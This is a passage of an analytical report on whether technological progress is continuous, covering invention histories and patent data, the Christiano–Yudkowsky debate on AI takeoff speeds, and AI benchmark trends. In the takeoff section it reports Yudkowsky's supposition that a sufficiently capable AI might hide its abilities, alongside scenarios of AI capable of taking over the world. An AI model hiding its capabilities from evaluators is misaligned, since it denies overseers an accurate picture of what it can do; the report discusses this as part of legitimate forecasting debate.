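Most of these series are modern and describe technologies that succeeded. Nagy and colleagues included every suitable series they could find, but they required at least ten uninterrupted years of cost and production data, which would exclude a product that failed after three years. Farmer and Lafond then removed 13 technologies without a clear fall in cost, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but their results therefore do not show how often progress stalls or reverses.

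The measurements also have gaps. Many of the chemical series end in the early 1970s because they come from a book published in 1972. The series for television sets tracks their cost but not the large improvement in their quality, so it understates progress.

Forecasts for new technologies are especially uncertain. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of using electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, notes that researchers often cannot measure a learning rate for a technology that people have barely begun to build. Its components may also become cheaper for different reasons. Even for established technologies, recent forecasts do not always assume that exponential progress will continue. *Agent-based macroeconomics for the UK's Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026) uses projections in which solar power keeps getting exponentially cheaper, reaching $3 to $15 per megawatt-hour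 by 2050, while the cost of wind power levels off at around $35.

For the history of inventions, the most important gap in cost series is that they usually begin after the invention. They can show whether a technology improved steadily once it was established, but not whether its first version broke an earlier trend. Much can happen before the data begin, and solar panels are an example. The main series that Farmer and Lafond used runs from 1980 to 2013 and shows prices falling by about 10 percent a year. But they also report that a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. If these figures are right, the price fell roughly 80-fold between 1956 and 1980, nearly twice as fast per year as it did afterwards.

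## Simultaneous invention and patent records

Lists of duplicate inventions and the text of old patents give some evidence of how close other people were to making an invention, which performance series that begin after the invention cannot show. Even if several people were close to making it, the invention did not necessarily continue a trend, because rival teams can be close to an enormous improvement as well as a small one.

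### Lists of duplicates

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor.

The sociologist Robert Merton collected about 260 cases of multiple discovery. In a 1961 passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he argued that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation. Part of his evidence was that the English scientist Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished, and other people later made them without knowing about his work. Merton (1963) noted that scientists, lawyers,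 engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all pointed out multiple discovery over the previous century and a half.

Merton's claim is hard to test because rivals usually stop working on a problem once somebody publishes the answer, so we can't tell whether they would have found it themselves. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy therefore looks at periods when politics kept researchers apart. During the First World War, the topics of scientific papers on the two sides grew less alike each year. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. These cases count against the strongest version of Merton's claim, since one side missed for decades what the other knew.

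### How common duplication is

Clancy points out that a list of duplicate inventions shows that duplication is possible but not how common it is. Measuring how common it is requires a sample that also includes inventions made only once. Brian Potter assembled such a sample for *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), using about 190 important inventions from 1800 to 1970 listed in a Wikipedia timeline.

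| Sample | Share duplicated | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' research projects, 1966 | about 2.5% | Clancy |
| Newly described protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% | Clancy |
| US patent applications with a rival claim to the same invention, 1996–2012 | 0.02% | Clancy |
| US patents reinvented within a later decade | at most about 8% | Clancy |
| Important inventions with two or more successes or near-successes | 38% | Potter |
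| Important inventions with any kind of duplicate | 55% | Potter |

Importance probably explains much of the difference. More scientists work on problems they expect to matter, and the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Potter's definition is also broader. His 55 percent includes people who only described a workable idea, such as the physicist Julius Lilienfeld, who filed a patent for a kind of transistor in 1926 but almost certainly could not have built a working one with the materials of the time.

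Clancy calculates that if an inventor gave up and somebody else had a 2 to 3 percent chance of making the discovery each year, the chance that nobody would make it within twenty years would be 54 to 67 percent. With a 10 percent chance each year, it would be only 12 percent. Inventions that many people recognise as valuable in advance are therefore likely to have a backup inventor, while most others are not.

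### Duplicates by chance

Some duplication would occur even if every success were a matter of luck. Suppose that many people search independently and each has a small chance of success. The number of successes for each possible invention then follows a Poisson distribution:

probability of k successes = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

Here λ is the average number of people who succeed. The last column below leaves out inventions that nobody makes, since they never appear in a historian's sample.

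| Average successes, λ | Nobody succeeds | One person succeeds | Two or more succeed | Duplicates as share of inventions made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |

When λ is 1, duplicates make up 42 percent of the inventions people make, yet people miss more than a third of the possible ones. Potter's 38 percent corresponds to a λ of about 0.9, which would mean that people missed about 41 percent of equally accessible inventions over the same period. Luck can therefore play a large part in which inventions appear and when, even if the rate of duplication is high.

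The model is based on the unrealistic assumption that every possible invention is equally easy to find. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) examined four collections of scientific discoveries made independently by more than one person, including Merton's, and found more cases with many discoverers than a Poisson distribution predicts. This fits Clancy's evidence that a few problems attract most of the effort. Li and colleagues take their results as support for Merton's view that breakthroughs are inevitable, but this does not follow, because their collections contain only discoveries that somebody made.

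### Lemley's famous inventors

*The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (Lemley, 2011) reviews the histories of 15 celebrated technologies, from the steam engine to polypropylene, and concludes that nearly all major inventions came from several people working at about the same time, from gradual improvement, or from both. Most of Lemley's exceptions were accidents, such as Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin. The only deliberate invention he accepts as an exception is the photocopier, which Chester Carlson developed by a route that nobody else was following.

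The evidence for gradual improvement is stronger than the evidence for simultaneous invention. The telegraph is a good example of both, and the US Supreme Court found that Samuel Morse and three Europeans had invented it too close together to have learned from one another. But Lemley's account of the aeroplane describes the Wrights' predecessors but names no one else who made a controlled, powered flight at about the same time. He also concedes that the rival claimants to the laser patent had worked together, so they were not independent.

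*A Critique of Mark Lemley’s “The Myth of the Sole Inventor”* (2011), by John Howells and Ron Katznelson, also disputes the facts in Lemley's accounts of Edison, the Wrights, Watt, Fleming and an early car patent. They do not list the telephone among the disputed cases. In *Lemley Responds* (2011), Lemley rejected their argument and complained of personal attacks.

### Bell, Gray and the telephone

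On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell applied for a patent on what he called an improvement in telegraphy. Within hours, Elisha Gray filed a caveat for a telephone. Both men proposed to send a voice along a wire by making an electric current rise and fall with the sound.

Earlier inventors had developed several of the telephone's parts. In 1860, Philipp Reis made a transmitter, which turns sound into an electrical signal. Hermann von Helmholtz built an apparatus that produced artificial vowel sounds, and Bell testified that learning about it had prompted his experiments. Lemley thinks Bell's main contribution was deciding to vary the strength of the current, but Edison was experimenting with that as well.

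Bell's and Gray's designs worked on the same principle but used different parts. In Gray's transmitter, the voice moved a rod in a liquid, which changed the circuit's resistance. In the transmitter Bell drew for his patent, the voice moved a piece of iron near an electromagnet. Gray's receiver worked better than Bell's. Bell first got his telephone to work in March, using a liquid transmitter. People have argued ever since about whether he had learned of Gray's design. Potter found it hard to decide whether Gray's telephone was a serious development effort or only a description.

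Whether Bell and Gray made the same invention depends on how broadly one describes it. Bell's patent claimed any device that transmitted sound through electrical undulations shaped like the vibrations of the air, and Gray's design fits that description. A description that included how the transmitter worked would distinguish the two designs. If the invention is a working telephone, neither man had made one by 14 February. The Supreme Court upheld Bell's broad claim in 1888, although three of the seven justices thought another inventor, Daniel Drawbaugh, had a better claim to be first.

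The same problem affects every list of duplicates. Broad descriptions such as "telephone" or "steamboat" produce many matches, and narrow ones produce few.

### Small changes or new ideas

Historians also disagree about how much inventions owe to earlier ones. S. C. Gilfillan, in *The Sociology of Invention* (1935), and George Basalla, in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988), described invention as an accumulation of small changes to existing artefacts. A well-documented device that resembled nothing before it would be evidence against this view. But with hindsight, one can nearly always find a distant predecessor, so a fair test would specify in advance how similar an earlier device must be to count as one.

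A jump in performance would not refute Gilfillan or Basalla, because a small change in design can have a large effect. The superconductor YBCO, for example, was a large jump in performance, although it was closely related to a ceramic from the year before.

In 1990, the economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguished microinventions, which are small steps that improve existing techniques, from macroinventions, which are radical ideas "without a clear precedent". He thought that macroinventions depended largely on chance and did not respond to economic forces. Evidence that the supposed macroinventions had close precursors, or that they followed economic conditions, would count against his view.

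In *Patterns of Innovation during the Industrial Revolution*, Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero (2020) tested this distinction on 13,070 English patents from 1700 to 1850. They scored each patent by how often it appeared in contemporary technical and legal literature and modern histories of technology, and how often its inventor appeared in biographical dictionaries. They classed the top 0.5 percent, about 65 patents, as macroinventions.

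Patents for macroinventions arrived at random intervals, although 65 in 150 years are too few to rule out modest clustering. Patents for microinventions came in clusters and tended to increase when the economy grew. More than half of the macroinventions had appeared by 1800, compared with 16 percent of the microinventions. This timing supports Mokyr's idea that a few major inventions prompt many later improvements.

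Nuvolari and colleagues selected macroinventions by reputation, so their study does not show that these inventions lacked precedents. The highest-scoring patent is for Watt's separate condenser, which improved an engine that had been pumping water for more than half a century. They also found that professional engineers played a large part in macroinventions, contrary to Robert Allen's suggestion that these typically came from people outside the trade.

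### Scoring patents by their words

Comparing the text of patents is one way to measure precedent without relying on the inventor's fame. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) compared the wording of more than nine million US patents to find those that differed from earlier patents but resembled later ones.

They began by giving each word in a patent a weight:

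weight = (word's share of the patent's text) × ln(earlier patents ÷ (1 + earlier patents containing the word))

This gives rare words more influence. If there are 10,000 earlier patents, the logarithm is 6.9 for a word that appears in nine of them and 0.7 for one that appears in 4,999. When comparing two patents, the researchers calculate each term's rarity as of the earlier patent's date. "Alternating current" therefore counts as a rare phrase when they compare Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent with a General Motors patent from 1990, even though thousands of patents had used it by then.

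Each comparison produces a similarity between 0, for patents with no words in common, and 1, for patents that use the same words in the same proportions. The researchers then calculate:

importance = total similarity to patents from the next 10 years ÷ total similarity to patents from the previous 5 years

If a patent's similarities to later patents add up to 300 and its similarities to earlier ones add up to 100, it scores 3. A routine patent in a busy field might total 300 for each and score 1. The researchers subtract the average score for patents issued in the same year, to correct for changes in language and in the number of patents. They call the patents with the top 10 percent of adjusted scores breakthroughs.

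Breakthroughs per person rose in three waves, from 1870 to 1880, from 1920 to 1935, and from 1985 onwards. Most of the patents associated with the telephone are in the top 1 percent. Citations are a poor guide to patents this old. For example, Bell's telephone patent received its first recorded citation in 1956.

To check their text method, Kelly and colleagues scored about 250 historically important patents. On average, these ranked above 74 percent of all patents by wording and 54 percent by citations. Adjusting for the year of issue changed the figures to 78 and 75 percent, so the text method's main advantage is in comparing patents from different eras. But it ranks the patents for pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth.

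The study defines the top 10 percent as breakthroughs, so it cannot show how rare breakthroughs are. It also does not measure how well an invention worked. A patent can introduce new vocabulary for a machine that performs no better than its rivals.

An invention that appears to have no precursor may also have had one that the patent data miss. Elias Howe's 1846 sewing-machine patent had no close match among patents from the previous five years and sixteen among those from the next five. But Lemley reports that Walter Hunt had invented a sewing machine by 1834, before both the five-year window and the start of the patent data. The study also leaves out foreign patents and unpatented inventions, such as John Atanasoff's early electronic computer. Gray's filing of 14 February 1876 is missing too, because it was a caveat and not a patent.

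Simultaneous invention can also distort the scores. If two rivals patent similar machines a year apart, the similarity makes the first patent look more influential and the second less original, even if the second inventor knew nothing of the first.

### Rival teams and the size of an advance

The telephone and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic both had several contenders, but only the flight coincided with a large jump in the performance records compiled by AI Impacts. If Alcock and Brown had failed, one of the other teams preparing to cross would probably have succeeded soon afterwards, producing a jump about as large.

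## The argument from technological history to AI

Paul Christiano, who helped start AI Impacts, argues that rivalry will usually prevent jumps in AI, because when many people work on something valuable, somebody normally builds a slightly worse version before anybody builds the one that changes the world. But rivalry between teams did not prevent a jump in the record when aircraft first flew the Atlantic non-stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, thinks the history of technology supports Christiano's argument much less than Christiano supposes.

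### Christiano's case for continuity

Christiano made his case in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds", where "takeoff" means the transition from AI with modest effects to AI that far exceeds human abilities. He predicts that world economic output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which summarises the dispute. The economy would therefore grow at about 19 percent a year for several years, compared with about 3 percent now, before growth reached 100 percent.

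The prediction depends partly on people putting more effort into technologies that are more valuable. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay in a written exchange that quotes much of it. Christiano reasons that if somebody can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for somebody to spend half as much on an AI that would only transform the world. He also expects competitors to have already made the easy improvements. He thinks AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat a champion at the board game Go, advanced so fast because a large laboratory had entered a field where the best programs had been written by individual programmers.

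He also assumes that weak versions of an AI system are useful. In 2021 he considered OpenAI's Codex, an early AI system for writing computer code, almost useless, but expected each successor to be a little better and earn a little more. If a system 90 percent as good as the final one were worthless, AI's usefulness would jump when the final one arrived.

Finally, the argument requires that no single undiscovered idea separates weak AI from powerful AI. If one did, more work on everything else would achieve little until somebody found it. Christiano thinks this pattern is historically uncommon, and that AI applications have so far depended relatively little on key insights.

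Many of the large discontinuities in AI Impacts' survey occurred where one of these conditions failed. An unfinished transatlantic telegraph cable was worthless, the atomic bomb depended on the discovery of fission, and hardly anyone had wanted a weapon like the Paris Gun. These cases support Christiano's reasoning about when progress is smooth, but they cannot show that AI meets the conditions.

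### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepts that inventions have precursors, but argues that people can always find them in hindsight. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their powered aircraft, but "they weren't prototypes that flew but 80% slower". An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to, but that gave nobody useful warning.

The Wrights are a weaker example than he suggests. Their 1902 glider, under full control, flew nearly three-quarters as far as their powered aircraft did a year later, though no earlier prototype had flown under power.

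He argues more generally that similar technology need not produce similar results. An AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights might have far less than 95 percent of the final system's ability. He suggests that no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin, used 95 percent of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

Yudkowsky relies most heavily on human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have had far less effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies will deliberately pursue useful abilities. Yudkowsky answers that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small change to a brain evidently can produce much broader abilities. This shows that such a jump is possible, but one case from biology is weak evidence of how likely it is when engineers are looking for the change.

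Progress that later looks continuous may also have seemed abrupt to people at the time. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose intelligence score triples every year. When the score rises from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports an improvement on some test. When it rises at the same rate from 66 to 200, society changes completely.

The same problem arose in a dispute about language models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, mostly continued the existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The writer Gwern objected that nobody could have used the trend to predict which abilities would appear at which score. Christiano responds to such objections by asking for a better measure, such as revenue or jobs, and forecasting gradual change in that instead.

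Both are partly right. People could anticipate the first non-stop Atlantic flight from improvements in aircraft range only because they knew the width of the ocean. Nobody knows what perplexity, if any, corresponds to the ability to run a company or design a weapon.

### Whether the Wrights' field was too small

Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed the Wrights again a week later, joined by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. Christiano argued that the Wrights' aircraft had to become much better before it mattered economically, and that this was closely related to why so few people were working on it. As an innovation becomes valuable, it attracts money and competitors and starts to improve the way an industry does. He thought AI was already well into that stage.

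He called the atomic bomb the outer limit of what looked plausible for AI, but noted that it took years and tens of billions of dollars, and that the country that built it accounted for about 35 percent of the world's munitions spending. Yudkowsky replied that someone determined to see smooth progress in industries could dismiss the bomb too, by measuring destruction per dollar across the whole weapons industry.

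Christiano's answer explains early aviation well, but it changes the measure from what a machine can do to what it is worth. A slow start in the market should reassure somebody worried about the first dangerous AI only if danger and commercial value grow together. Yudkowsky doubts that they will, because regulators could keep self-driving cars off the road for years while laboratories build much stronger systems, and a sufficiently capable AI might hide its abilities.

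He also thinks a field can receive a trillion dollars while almost nobody pursues the approach that turns out to work. Many companies were investing in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other well-funded team of similar size was building a system like it.

### Turning history into a probability

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable cases. To apply one to AI, a forecaster chooses a set of comparable cases, lowers the rate if researchers picked cases that already looked discontinuous, and adjusts for how AI differs from them.

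The choice of reference class is easy to abuse. Astral Codex Ten calls the exchange of analogies "reference class tennis". Yudkowsky's favourites include nuclear weapons, Bitcoin and human evolution, while Christiano's include computers, chess programs and ships. Ships can also count against Christiano's view that progress is usually gradual, since ship size was one of the subjects most prone to sudden jumps in AI Impacts' survey.

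The next table starts from three survey results and adjusts each in two steps. The first step assumes that half of any field's chance of a big jump still lies ahead for AI. The second shows how the result changes if evidence about AI multiplies or divides the odds by three. Both adjustments are made up for illustration.

| Comparison class | Share with a jump | Half still ahead | If AI evidence favours a jump | If it favours continuity |
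|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' trends, large and robust jumps | 32% | 16% | 36% | 6% |
| Sempere's technologies, big jumps | 24% | 12% | 29% | 4% |
| Sempere's technologies, his guess for large and robust jumps | 8% | 4% | 11% | 1% |

The calculation uses odds, which are the probability divided by one minus the probability. A 4 percent chance means odds of about 0.042. Tripling those odds gives 0.125, or an 11 percent chance.

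The first row needs the largest discount for selection. Christiano's argument is about usefulness, so he might prefer a narrower class, AI Impacts' six product performance proxies. None of the six had a large discontinuity. A common rule for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives an estimated rate of one in eight, or about 13 percent.

The estimate depends even more on whether discontinuities are counted per year or per record. AI Impacts' rate of one large robust discontinuity per thousand years implies a chance of about 1 percent in any decade. Its rate of 1.4 percent per new record implies about an even chance of at least one such discontinuity if an AI metric has 50 new records in a decade. The yearly rate probably understates the risk in a field where researchers constantly test new designs, while the rate per record overstates it, because records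 that come close together are usually small steps.

A hundred years of progress is also a high threshold for a fast-moving field. If an AI ability doubled every year, a system only five years ahead of trend would be 32 times as good as expected. AI could therefore surprise forecasters in dangerous ways without any large discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense.

History therefore justifies starting with a low or moderate probability that AI will break the trend, but not with near-certainty that it will advance smoothly. In the table, the resulting probability depends at least as much on the evidence about AI as on the choice of survey.

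### What Korzekwa expects

Korzekwa offers his four patterns as a default expectation for AI, though he thinks AI is unlikely to match them exactly. If AI does follow them, major new abilities would first appear in systems that work rather poorly, and much more valuable or dangerous versions would follow quickly. Notable advances would probably come before each new ability, though not always in direct ancestors of the system that first achieves it. Experts would still disagree about whether the ability is feasible, and which methods could produce it, until somebody demonstrates it.

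He allows for an important exception. A multibillion-dollar government effort, for example, might produce a first version that is already a major global risk.

This default gives some support to each side. Christiano predicts a poor first version, but such a version may not provide much time. Surgeons successfully used a laser on an eye within 18 months of the first laser. Persistent disagreement also makes a warning easier to ignore. Korzekwa blames scepticism and confusion about penicillin's properties for much of a ten-year delay in developing it, even though the substance already existed.

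### How AI differs from earlier technologies

The most important difference is that AI can help improve AI. Past performance records mostly reflect the work of human researchers, who thought no faster at the end than at the beginning. Astral Codex Ten recounts Yudkowsky's objection to the idea that computer chips would keep improving at their old pace after superhuman AI arrived. If researchers thought a million times as fast, and thinking were the only limit, an improvement that used to take 18 months would take 47 seconds. In practice it would take far longer, because they would have to wait for experiments and factories, but there would still be no reason to expect the old trend to hold.

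Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. A small change in the multiplication factor can greatly change the outcome. A million neutrons multiplying by 0.999 per generation fall to about 45 after 10,000 generations, but at 1.001 they grow to about 22 billion.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the nuclear analogy is imperfect because AI has no equivalent of lost neutrons. Any system that can keep improving itself is in some sense above the threshold, so the outcome depends on how long each improvement takes. An AI that needs a century to improve itself slightly will fall far behind its human developers. Christiano therefore expects AI to overtake human researchers when it improves AI about as fast as they do, perhaps one doubling a year.

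How smoothly this happens depends on what people still have to do. If AI instantly completes its share of a research project and the rest takes as long as before, then:

speed of research = 1 ÷ (1 − share automated)

Automating half the work of research doubles its speed, automating 90 percent makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99 percent makes it a hundred times as fast. If the automated share rose steadily by ten percentage points a year, research would take five years to double in speed and only four more to become ten times as fast as at the start. Christiano expects the final speed-up to be more gradual, because by the time people leave the process entirely they will be making only modest improvements to its output. In either case, partial automation would noticeably speed up research before full automation arrived, which supports the case for continuity.

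Software can also be copied at once. Saw gins took decades to displace roller gins among growers of Upland cotton, but a company can put a new model on every computer it controls in a day. This makes a sudden change in use more likely, although running many copies still takes chips and electricity, and customers may take years to reorganise their work. Fast copying does not make the best available model improve suddenly, and it can smooth progress by letting companies release small improvements often.

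Heavy investment counts in favour of continuity, but a sudden jump in spending would weaken this argument. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano says that his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Spending can change quickly, since one encouraging result can persuade a laboratory to use ten times as much computing power on the next attempt.

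Measured scaling trends also support Christiano's view. Developers can estimate how much a larger model will improve on some measures, whereas early aircraft designers could not make comparable estimates. Christiano told Cotra and Yudkowsky that new ideas in AI were increasingly worth no more than modest increases in model size. Scaling trends are less helpful for abilities that nobody has learned to predict from them.

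### Continuous progress can be very fast

Christiano's "slow takeoff" is slow only in comparison with Yudkowsky's. If world output doubled in four years, then in two, then in one, the one-year doubling would start only six years after the four-year doubling began. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* makes the same point about the term. Early AI systems speed up AI research a little, and later ones do most of it, so the last stages take much less time than the first.

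Christiano describes AI research getting twice as fast, then twice as fast again after six months, and again after three. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, the total would be:

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

No step in this sequence breaks the accelerating trend, but infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. Something would slow the process before then, perhaps a shortage of chips or the time experiments take. Even so, a government that needed three years to pass a law could see only gradual change and still act too late.

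Evolution is another reason not to assume that a path with many intermediate steps will be long. Humans are separated from their common ancestor with chimpanzees by about seven million years, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution. An Astral Codex Ten post calculates that, on the same scale, AI would go from chimpanzee level to human level in about a year. The post calls this comparison very forced, and it is no basis for a forecast.

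### How the predictions have fared

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet, because steady growth that ends in a sudden catastrophe looks like any other steady growth until the catastrophe happens. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Forecasters on Metaculus put the probability of his four-year doubling at 69 percent after the debate, about four points lower than before. Astral Codex Ten concluded that Christiano had won on the absolute numbers, but that opinion had moved towards Yudkowsky.

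Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually bet on whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, with Yudkowsky giving it the higher chance. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced that their systems had reached the gold-medal standard. This somewhat favours Yudkowsky, but only as evidence that progress was faster than Christiano expected, because a fast trend could have produced the same result without a jump.

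Coding assistants are a better test of continuity. In 2021 Christiano guessed that Codex's annual revenue would quickly reach a level below $10 million and then double every year, which implies less than $160 million by 2025. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its coding tool alone was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, so Christiano's guess about the pace was much too low. But he was right that companies would sell a series of weaker coding assistants before they had a very powerful one, whereas Yudkowsky had thought that stagnation or a massive leap would be equally unsurprising.

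Recent writers still disagree about how far to trust continuity. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) essentially adopts Christiano's argument, while the 2026 review for RAND recommends watching for jumps that extrapolation would miss.

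## Performance records of AI systems

Performance records of AI systems are more direct evidence about whether AI progress is continuous than comparisons with aircraft or bombs. AI Impacts' survey includes two such records, for chess programs and image recognition, and neither contains a single advance worth more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Newer records combine many abilities, and they show much faster progress since 2024 than before.

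### Chess and image recognition

The chess record is the more informative of the two because it covers 34 years. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another on standard hardware and gives each an Elo rating. On this scale, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 percent. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses Wikipedia's figures for the best rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. The ratings rose very regularly except in 2008, when the best program was four years ahead of the trend.

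Part of that jump came from a change in testing hardware. The association moved some programs to a much faster computer just as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took first place. The average program on the list gained about 120 points at the time. But Rybka also jumped on rating lists whose hardware had not changed, so the program contributed too.

The image-recognition record is much too short to support a similar conclusion. In the ImageNet competition, teams wrote programs to label photographs, and every team's program mislabelled at least 25 percent of them in 2010 and 2011. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet mislabelled 16.4 percent. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, AlexNet was three years ahead of the trend when progress is measured by the error rate, four years when measured by its logarithm and six years when measured by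 its reciprocal.

All three figures depend on a single yearly change, from 2010 to 2011, when the best error rate fell by slightly more than two percentage points. AlexNet's three-year lead in the error rate would have been about six years if the 2010 winner had been one point more accurate, and about two years if it had been one point less accurate. A single change also isn't enough to estimate how much progress normally varies from year to year, which the random-walk model requires.

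However well AlexNet performed, its raw error rate could hardly have been ten years ahead of the earlier trend, because eleven years of progress at that pace would have reduced the error rate to about zero. AI Impacts also calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". AlexNet's result is therefore very weak evidence that AI progress is smooth.

### Epoch's index of many tests

General-purpose AI models take hundreds of different tests, so comparing them over time requires a common scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, works somewhat like an Elo rating with tests in place of opponents. For a similar index of mathematics questions, Epoch AI uses this formula:

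probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *a* measures how sharply success on a question depends on ability. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. Epoch finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the models' results, then rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

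Epoch AI updated its separate straight lines for ordinary and reasoning models using data up to September 2026. The line for ordinary models rises by 6 points a year, and the line for reasoning models by 14. The last two columns below are calculated from these lines, with the line for ordinary models extended beyond its last data point in February 2025.

| Model | Released | ECI | Months ahead of older trend | Months ahead of newer trend |
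|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 8 | −1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 16 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 35 | 1 |

The newer line starts about 4.7 points above the older one, equal to nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026 the gap had grown to about 18 points, or nearly three years of progress at that rate. Roughly three-quarters of that gap therefore came from faster growth, and the rest from the initial jump.

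In September 2024, Epoch's 90 percent range for the next model on the older trend was about 127 to 138. The first reasoning model, o1-mini, fell inside that range, so its score would not have revealed the change. Three months later, o1 was clearly above the range.

The cause and date of the acceleration are less certain than the acceleration itself. Epoch notes that developers began using more computing power to run models, and more reinforcement learning to train them, around the time reasoning models appeared. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful answers, so it works best where a computer can check them. The measures that accelerated were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the ECI's acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-mini.

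Scores have continued to rise since the period covered by the table. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. The newer trend reaches 166 in late September 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now lead the index, but in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that neither met Epoch's standard for an employee when given some of Epoch's own work.

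A more basic objection is that a point on such an index may not always represent the same amount of improvement. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that, unlike a temperature scale, no measure of AI capability has equal units. This is a serious problem for claims about acceleration, because stretching the upper part of the scale would turn a straight line into an accelerating curve.

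Sempere's method of counting how long others took to catch up avoids this problem because it requires only the order of the models. In Epoch's data, o1 held the record for about three and a half months before Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it. GPT-4 held it the longest, for almost a year from March 2023, while the *Great Eastern* remained the longest ship for 41 years.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) named the measure a model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Length is the time a human expert would need, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

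METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that can be written as:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^k)

The constant k measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon completes 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour ones.

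In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the longest horizon had doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. He had thought much faster progress was possible in 2025, but he saw no very large jumps.

A larger advance came in February 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, while Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, the newer model's lead was:

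log₂(12 ÷ 5) × 7 − 2.5 ≈ 6 months

At the faster 2025 pace, Opus 4.6 was only about three months ahead. But its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which puts it anywhere from two months behind the seven-month trend to two years ahead.

The estimate is so uncertain because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR (2026) had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. In March, METR (2026) fixed a statistical mistake that had inflated some recent horizons. The correction lowered them by up to 20 percent, or about two months of progress on the long-run trend. By May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached a horizon of at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and only five of the suite's 228 tasks were that long.

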